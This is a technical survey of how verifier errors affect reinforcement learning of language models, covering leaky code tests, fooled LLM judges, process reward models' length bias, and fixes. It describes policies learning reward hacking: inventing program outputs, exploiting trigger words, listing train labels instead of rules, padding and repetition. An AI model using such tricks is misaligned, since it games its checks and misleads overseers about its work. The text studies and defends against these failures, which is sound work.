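Code tests more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because they try only a limited number of inputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Of the solutions from an untrained model that passed these tests, 15.3% failed a larger set averaging 105 tests per task.

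Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. A judge receives the response as text, so wording unrelated to the answer can affect its verdict. In one set of experiments they cite, short responses with no content raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

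These tendencies have exceptions. The survey mentions a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. When language models wrote tests to repair leaky ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's direction of error depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model.

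### The factor by which errors weaken the reward

Let f_p be the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and f_n the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − f_n and a wrong one earns f_p. The difference is

$$J=(1-f_n)-f_p=1-f_p-f_n$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. If a share c of the responses is correct, the average reward is f_p + Jc. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

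$$\text{correct: } J(1-c)\qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -Jc$$

When a response earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, its advantage is its reward minus the mean reward. If a fraction c of responses are correct, a perfect verifier gives correct responses an advantage of 1 − c and wrong ones −c. Verifier errors multiply both expected advantages by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.6. If half the responses are correct, a correct one earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The mean is 0.4, so the expected advantages are +0.3 and −0.3 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. If J is 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy learns nothing. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, so training teaches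 the policy to give wrong answers.

The formula holds if the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on its wording, format or length. It is exact for advantages that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. For GRPO, which does divide by it, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a large group the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by

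$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

where a is the share of responses that the verifier accepts.

They tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the tests. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
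|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 matches the theory. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors with J above 0 only slow training, so J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Their runs ended before the noisy verifiers caught up with the perfect one, so the experiment doesn't confirm this prediction.

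At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to a result about the late stage of learning, but that result predicts faster progress for a verifier with no false negatives, and that verifier did worse here. A better explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the advantage of each accepted response when the verifier accepts few. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, in groups of eight responses, the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by 2.25 with a perfect verifier, 0.75 with one that makes only the false negatives, and 0.60 with one that makes only the false positives.

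### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

The policy cannot learn to exploit random verifier errors. But if a verifier accepts every response with a certain feature, even when the answer is wrong, the policy can learn to produce that feature more often. The error rate then rises during training, and a value of J measured at the start no longer applies.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two cases on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They started with a perfect verifier, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives pass@1, the share of single responses that are correct, on 500 new sums:

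| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word that fits sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
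| Accepts any response with a word tied to invented results | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The scores of 85.6% and 0.6% come from two trained models. The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% or 53.3%, depending on the sampling temperature, so training with the last error destroyed an ability the model already had. The policy learned to write a short program and then make up its output, a style of response in which the rewarded word was common, instead of only inserting that word into otherwise sound solutions.

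Accepting near misses did less damage because a policy still has to do most of the arithmetic to get a close answer. But by about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every response. Responses within most groups then received equal rewards, so learning stopped.

To predict which errors cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

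Here S_t is the set of responses with the feature, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. They trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a verifier that wrongly accepted a different three-word phrase. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative C tended to cause collapse. For example, training with a phrase that had a C of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses left the true reward at 0.02. Another phrase had almost the same C, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It did little harm. The policy learned to solve the sums without using the phrase, and the true reward reached 0.89. When C was positive, both common and rare phrases usually led to a plateau.

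The verifier's initial error rate therefore predicted the results poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. Accepting near misses on one side encourages the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Another verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths. This was hard for the policies to exploit, and in most runs the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training only slowed. The effect was greatest for lengths around 300, close to the average length the models reached with a perfect verifier. So length-related false positives can distort training, but mainly when the policy already writes responses of about the accepted length.

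A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to write answers whose language the identification program got wrong. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay. If the verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy can't avoid the false negatives, because no response to those problems earns a reward.

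### How accepted errors reinforce themselves

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for accepted errors to spread. They divide responses into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that there are no false negatives. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of these groups, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. When training follows the gradient of the expected reward, q grows exactly when

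$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. If the first term is negative enough, learning to solve the task outweighs this tendency.

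In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B learned to exploit a verifier that checked only the last two digits of an answer. The task was to replace digits according to given rules, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first trained the model on examples that included copied hints, so the experiment shows how far exploitation can go but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

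### Leaky tests without exploitation

False positives in real tests don't always make the trained model much worse. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with GRPO, using the original tests for one group of runs and the larger set of tests for another. Everything else was the same, and each group had five runs of 400 steps. The average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, all scored with the larger set, the models trained with the original tests scored 0.20 points lower than the others. The study's upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, and both groups improved on the untrained model.

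The extra reward therefore came from easier tests, not from greater ability. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the task, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. No single trick worked across tasks. When right and wrong programs both passed, they received the same advantage, so training did not favour the wrong ones.

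When Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives, only 47.6% were definitely wrong programs, and many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set of tests. The small size of the models also limits the finding. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to code that the larger set of tests had rejected. A stronger model or a longer run might exploit such cases more.

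### Why studies of noisy verifiers disagree

Most studies that find noisy verifiers tolerable use random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when Ang Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. When Lv's team inverted the rewards for half of the questions, the model failed to learn, as expected at J = 0.

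Studies that report serious damage often use errors that favour particular wrong answers. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The reward in this setup reinforces mistakes that the model already tends to make. But the model can't apply the same mistake to every problem, which may be why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing as it did when Egashira and colleagues rewarded a particular word.

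Differences in training settings also explain part of the disagreement. Omar El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping. When the number of passes is fixed, a model that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the pull towards the reference model. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so longer training doesn't close the gap in accuracy.

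J does not explain some results. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about whether clipping, memorized test problems or the strength of the model explains this. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance for errors may be specific to these models and to older benchmarks.

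### Rescuing rejected right answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a second verifier is most useful for reviewing the answers they reject. *TinyV* uses a small language model for this. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model has 1.5 billion parameters, raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and adds 6% to the time per training step. The paper doesn't report the model's false positive rate.

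That rate determines whether the arrangement helps. Suppose the rules have a false negative rate of f_n and no false positives. If the second model rescues a share s of the wrongly rejected answers but also accepts a share e of the wrong ones, then

$$J=1-f_n(1-s)-e$$

The second model raises J only if e is less than f_n·s. If the rules reject 14% of right answers (f_n) and the second model accepts half of those (s), e must be below 7%.

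Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using the rule-based Hugging Face checker together with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model not specially trained to verify answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. In general science, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers, adding a specially trained verifier raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 41.4% to 45.0%.

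### Making model verifiers harder to fool

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee a better reward in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On responses that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. When they used it to train a policy, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to earn rewards with meaningless output. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone.

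The fine-tuned model was a generative verifier, which writes an analysis before its verdict, whereas a discriminative verifier gives the verdict directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds with 13 types of deceptive answer. Some types often fooled generative verifiers, in one case 77.9% of the time, but in the main results no type fooled xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, more than 1.1% of the time. In a training run where xVerify-3B reviewed the answers that the rules had rejected, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% and did not collapse late in the run.

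The researchers suggest that deceptive text can steer a verifier's written analysis, while a direct verdict offers less to manipulate. This is plausible, but both discriminative verifiers in the study came from the xVerify family, so their training data may also explain the difference. A verifier's weakness also does not always lead to exploitation. The ordinary R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was easy to fool in the tests, yet the policy never learned to exploit it, though a stronger policy might.

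Developers can also add deceptive wrong responses, labelled as wrong, to the verifier's training data. One source is an automated search for text that makes the verifier accept wrong answers. *AdvJudge-Zero*, a study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, fine-tuned a judge on the results of such a search. Over ten GRPO runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges on two datasets. A new search still found text that made the improved judges accept wrong answers 8.75% to 31% of the time, so developers need to repeat the search and the training. Another method trains the verifier on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which teaches it not to accept the opening of a solution as an answer. This reduced false positives from known tricks to 0.1%, but the researchers tested it only on fixed responses,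 not during policy training.

### Checking the verifier during training

Occasional use of a perfect verifier can limit the damage from an imperfect one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when a perfect verifier was used at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the feature that the imperfect verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct working.

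Moya and colleagues prove that detecting when a verifier accepts wrong answers requires outside information about correctness, such as a person's judgement or a stronger set of tests. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier, even though every accepted response is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same responses, rewards and updates in both, so no one can tell the tasks apart by analysing these records.

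The method audits a sample of accepted responses to determine which are truly correct. It then lowers the probability of the errors it finds, leaving out the part of that change that would slow the growth in accepted responses. On the digit task, it raised the share of correct responses to 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and to 95.2% with audits of a quarter. The labels in this test were exact, and a simple rule could generate them.

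Audits can also start before training. For each MBPP task, Zhang drew 16 solutions from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. One round of sampling therefore lets developers repair the weakest tests first.

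## Rewards for the reasoning itself, and their bias towards length

Even a perfect check of the final answer gives full reward to a response that reaches the right answer through wrong working. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 4, a response can make two arithmetic slips that cancel out and still reach 492. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that such rewards encourage guessing, because trying candidate answers until one fits sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. Testing candidates can be a sound method, but a correct answer found that way earns the same reward as a lucky guess.

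Some developers reward the reasoning as well as the answer. They usually need a learned model to grade the reasoning, and such models tend to give longer text higher scores. A reward meant to improve the reasoning can therefore make it longer instead.

### Answers that don't depend on the working

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut a chain of thought off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) compares this with p_T, the probability after the whole chain:

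$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other 1. A CIR near zero means cutting the chain short hardly changes the answer.

Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns what a reader could learn from the chain of thought. The researchers delete the answer from it and show the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct.

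Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a matrix-manipulation task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, and the researchers take this to mean that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. CIR can also be low when the model finds the answer in the first few lines of its reasoning and uses the rest to check it. To test their interpretation, the researchers trained the model again, this time to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that answered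 directly. Where either measure was high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning therefore seemed to contribute little on the tasks where both measures were low.

Yu and colleagues found two changes that raised CIR and SR. On eight tasks where both were near zero, they trained the model before reinforcement learning to imitate explanations by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR after reinforcement learning reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. The second change was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

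CIR is also biased towards length when used as a reward. Suppose the decisive calculation comes halfway through a chain of 100 tokens, and the answer is very unlikely before it and nearly certain after it. CIR is then half its maximum. Adding 900 tokens of irrelevant text before the calculation raises CIR to 95% of its maximum, because the answer stays unlikely for more of the chain. A model can raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and SR still improved.

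### Passing a logic check without finding the rule

A final answer can also satisfy a checker without showing the ability the task is meant to teach. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explains the direction. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed each train's direction ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound"). A checker that only tests whether the output assigns the right direction to each train accepts both kinds of answer.

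The researchers exposed the lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same output again. The rule about red cars still works, but a statement about "train0" no longer applies to anything. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the one with new names.

Models from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which were trained with RLVR, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, produced none. Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also became more common with more reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

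These model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so a controlled training run gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model with Olmo 3's method, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed tasks appeared midway through training and kept growing. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. All the experiments used puzzles about trains, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are in mathematics.

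Some shortcuts looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, which it then listed by name. The researchers suggest that training may favour concealing the shortcut, but the model may only have been following the prompt, which asked for a rule. In either case, the remedy was a stricter test of the final output, with no grading of the chain of thought. Developers who have such a test can avoid the problems of learned graders.

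### How a process reward model works

When no program can check the working, developers often use a process reward model (PRM), a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Given the problem and the steps so far, it assigns one number to a token meaning "correct" and another to a token meaning "incorrect". A common score for the latest step is

$$q=\frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+}+e^{l_-}}$$

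where l₊ and l₋ are the two numbers. The score lies between 0 and 1.

The training labels come from people who mark each step as right or wrong, or from rollouts. To label a step by rollouts, a program stops the solution there, has a model complete it several times, and counts how many completions reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step might get a label of 0.75. Rollouts are cheaper than human labels, but they measure how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A false step may get a high label because a strong model recovers from it, and a sound step may get a low one because a weak model fails after it.

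In reinforcement learning, the step scores usually supplement the reward for the final answer. For example, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds a credit for each step to the advantage of the whole response. Tokens in two wrong responses to the same problem can then receive different updates. If the response that gave the answer 498 began with a sound remark about multiples of 12, a high score for that remark can offset its penalty for the wrong answer, while the later mistake still receives the full penalty.

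### Adding, averaging and taking the minimum

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, and the method they choose can create a length bias even if every score is accurate. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a sound step and 0.2 to a mistake. A restatement such as "so the number must be a multiple of 12" is true, so it also gets 0.9. The last column shows the sum of the natural logarithms of the scores.

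| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| The same, plus four restatements | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.84 |
| Three sound steps and a mistake | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 | −1.93 |
| The same, plus eight restatements | 10.1 | 0.84 | 0.2 | −2.77 |

When step scores are summed, four restatements double the score of a correct solution, and a padded wrong solution scores nearly three times as high as a concise correct one. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every step only partly helps. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, each restatement still adds 0.05.

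Taking the mean of the step scores removes the benefit of padding a solution whose steps are all equally sound. But padding can still raise a wrong solution's score from 0.73 to 0.84, because the restatements dilute the mistake. Adding steps can't raise the minimum score, so padding can't offset a mistake when the minimum is used.

Taking the minimum score instead favours short solutions when the PRM makes errors. If it wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a correct four-step solution avoids a low score 81% of the time, but a correct 20-step solution does so only 36% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the step reward as the logarithm of the step's score. Adding these rewards penalizes length more directly, because the logarithm of a score below 1 is negative, so each extra step lowers the total even when it is sound.

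*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when a policy trained on the sum of such scores, it learned to write steps that discussed how to approach a problem, which scored well, and to avoid the steps that solved it. The paper recommends giving each step credit according to the lowest score still to come instead of the sum. Even then, with a baseline computed per step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, and the policy learned to put everything into a single step with a huge number of tokens. The number of steps and the number of tokens can therefore move in opposite directions, and a reward that controls one may not control the other.

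Training can also reward only progress. If the reward for each step is the change in the predicted chance of success, a restatement that leaves the prediction unchanged receives no reward. This works only if the predictions don't themselves rise with length.

### Learned graders and longer text

Predictions and scores often rise with length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened solution steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword the steps verbosely. PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores. Taking the minimum score over steps does not protect against this bias, because a policy can raise the lowest score by making that step longer.

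The training data may be part of the cause. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, studied models that score whole responses by predicting human preferences. People had preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, so a model could beat chance by always choosing the longer one. The learned bias was strong among short responses, then flattened, and in some cases reversed slightly for very long ones. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct too little at some lengths and too much at others.

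CoLD combines such a subtraction with a second network that estimates the bias from a deliberately blurred version of the step. The corrected score is

$$r^*=r\,\sigma(b)-c\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell$$

where r is the PRM's score, b is the second network's output, σ is the logistic function, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and c and α are constants. During joint training, one loss term reduces the correlation between r and length, and another increases the correlation between b and length.

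The correction depends on the constants and on what the network learns, so it is less direct than its description as a subtraction of bias suggests. The formula's first two terms equal σ(b)(r − c). If b increases with length, these terms lower a long step's score when r is below c and raise it when r is above c. The training loss squares the correlation, so b can also decrease with length.

The measured results were nevertheless good. Zheng and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each problem and used a PRM to choose one, ranking solutions by their lowest-scoring step:

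| Scoring method | MATH500 accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8% | 556 |
| Length subtraction only | 44.8% | 495 |
| Subtraction and bias network, trained separately | 48.0% | 370 |
| Joint training without subtraction | 48.2% | 495 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2% | 313 |

(The paper's ablation table gives 43.2% for length subtraction alone, but the average it reports for that row matches 44.8%.) Hassid and colleagues found that choosing shorter solutions to the same problem can raise accuracy by itself, so better judgement of the steps may not explain all of the gain. It probably explains some, because joint training without the subtraction raised accuracy by 3.4 points at the same length as the subtraction alone. For solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, CoLD gained only 0.2 points on MATH500, though the chosen solutions were about a third shorter. In one GRPO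 run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, using CoLD to correct the PRM also gave higher accuracy and shorter responses.

Powerful general-purpose judges can have the same bias. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation in *RLAR*. In some runs GPT-5 scored every response. In others their system, also called RLAR, chose a suitable reward model or wrote a checking program for each task. The paper reports that responses were 30% longer after training with GPT-5 as the judge than after training that partly used rules. Its own averages show that they were longer than RLAR's by more than that, 43% for Llama and 48% for Qwen. The 30% figure is closer to the increase over the models before this training, which was 33% for Llama and 37% for Qwen.

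Despite the extra length, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 32.0% to 92.0% with GPT-5 as judge and to 93.7% with RLAR. In conversation, training with GPT-5 as judge led to higher scores than RLAR, but GPT-5 also gave those scores, so the experiment can't show whether the longer answers were better or only closer to GPT-5's preferences.

### When a likelihood bonus rewards repetition

A grader that doesn't judge quality can still have a length bias. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to answer requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. The reward came from a program that checked only the constraints. Qwen3-1.7B learned to satisfy more of them while writing less content. Its average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, and response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16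 on a ten-point scale.

To restore the content, the researchers tried a bonus for responses that the original model considered likely given the request alone:

$$\text{bonus}=\alpha\,e^{\bar\ell},\qquad \bar\ell=\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here x is the request without its constraints, y is the response, and L is the response's length. The average response grew to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell further, to 1.91. The share of adjacent token pairs that were distinct dropped from 71% to 18%, because the model had learned to repeat itself.

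Repetition raises the bonus under this formula because a language model assigns high probability to repeated text. For example, a 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.5 gets a bonus of 0.22α. Adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.45 and the bonus to 0.64α. Dividing by length doesn't prevent this, since the predictable tokens dilute the informative ones, just as restatements dilute a mistake in a mean of step scores.

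Yoon and colleagues fixed this by limiting the bonus to a range. Before training, the original model answers each request with and without its constraints, and the likelihoods of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. A response inside the range gets a fixed bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, and a response above the range gets no reward. Responses averaged 550 tokens and quality stayed at 4.01. Without the upper limit, length rose to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51. But with the range, the model satisfied only 28.8% of prompts' constraints, up from 22.2% before training but well below the 41.4% it reached with the constraint check alone.

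These were requests for written answers, and the bonus scored the answer rather than a chain of thought. But the same arithmetic applies to any reward based on average likelihood, including one for reasoning.

### Useful checks, repetition and padding

Some repeated or reflective passages correct errors, so removing all of them would be a mistake. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the parts of a reasoning trace depend on each other, separates checks made in the middle of a solution from checks made after the first complete answer. Models made about 19 mid-solution checks per trace and about six later ones. When a mid-solution check replaced an earlier statement, the replacement was more likely to be correct and to lead to the final answer. By contrast, earlier studies cited in the paper found that most checks of a complete answer end by restating it, whether or not it is right.

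In the example problem, a model that has written 498 might divide by 4, find a remainder of 2, and move on to 492. That check changes the result. Dividing 492 by 3 and by 4 doesn't change the result, but it could have caught a mistake, so it has some value too. Repeating the same two divisions has almost no value. Most PRMs would score all of these steps highly, because all of them are correct.

Models have exploited this bias towards length in several settings. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a reward for longer reasoning led a model to pad its output with line breaks or identical steps, and training could collapse permanently. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critique many times, and its responses became extremely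 long while it judged fewer cases correctly. The researchers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

Simple rules can catch the most obvious cases. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents that use tools, and its judge rewarded repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. An agent could earn this reward by running the same test several times without fixing anything. To prevent this, the paper adds a rule that gives a step −1 for patterns such as consecutive repetition and 0 otherwise. The rule never gives a positive reward, so an agent can't gain from it by adding steps. Such rules don't catch a step that restates an earlier one in new words.

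### Padding under an exact check

In most of these studies, the researchers can see that reward and answer quality have diverged, but can't compute how good the reasoning was. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task where they can. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that determines a decision.

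The model has to explain a decision by citing features. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of the smallest sets, and recall is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The exact reward combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. In one response from late in training, the model cited eight features where three carried the decision. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, so F₁ was 0.55. A verifier that asks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives that response full marks, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

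The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on imperfect versions of the reward while the exact check scored every response. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on rules it hadn't seen. Where the table has two values, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, early → late | Words, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 | 65 → 54, 67 → 50 |
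| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 | 65 → 57, 68 → 58 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 70 → 51 |

With the sufficiency and recall rewards, the model cited more features but used fewer words. A length penalty would not have discouraged this padding, which consisted of extra reasons rather than extra words. A precision term discourages it directly because each irrelevant reason lowers the reward.

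The language model in the last row did no measurable harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula calculated the score. This result is weak evidence about a judge that decides for itself whether reasoning is good, like GPT-5 in the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before training by testing each verifier on pairs of explanations with known true scores. The sufficiency verifier preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs and overestimated quality on average. The language model preferred the worse one in 9% and slightly underestimated quality. A verifier that misread each feature's citation 15% of the time also underestimated quality, and training on it lowered the true score to 0.678 and 0.648 without any padding. So a verifier that tends to underestimate quality prevents one kind of failure,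 but it can still do harm if it is noisy.

The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten repeat runs with different software and settings, and the effect was distinguishable from statistical noise in seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the variation. The padding also carried over to real access policies, where the padding model had the highest F₁ of all the models tested, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. Citing nearly everything happened to produce a high F₁ on those policies, so developers who look only at a combined score can miss padding even when the score includes precision.

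### What step-level feedback adds

The same experiment shows why developers accept these risks. When the reward depended only on the decision, nearly every response was right, so the responses in a group usually received the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. With the exact check of the reasons, there were only 11 and 24 such steps. Step scores can also distinguish between responses to a problem so hard that every final answer is wrong.

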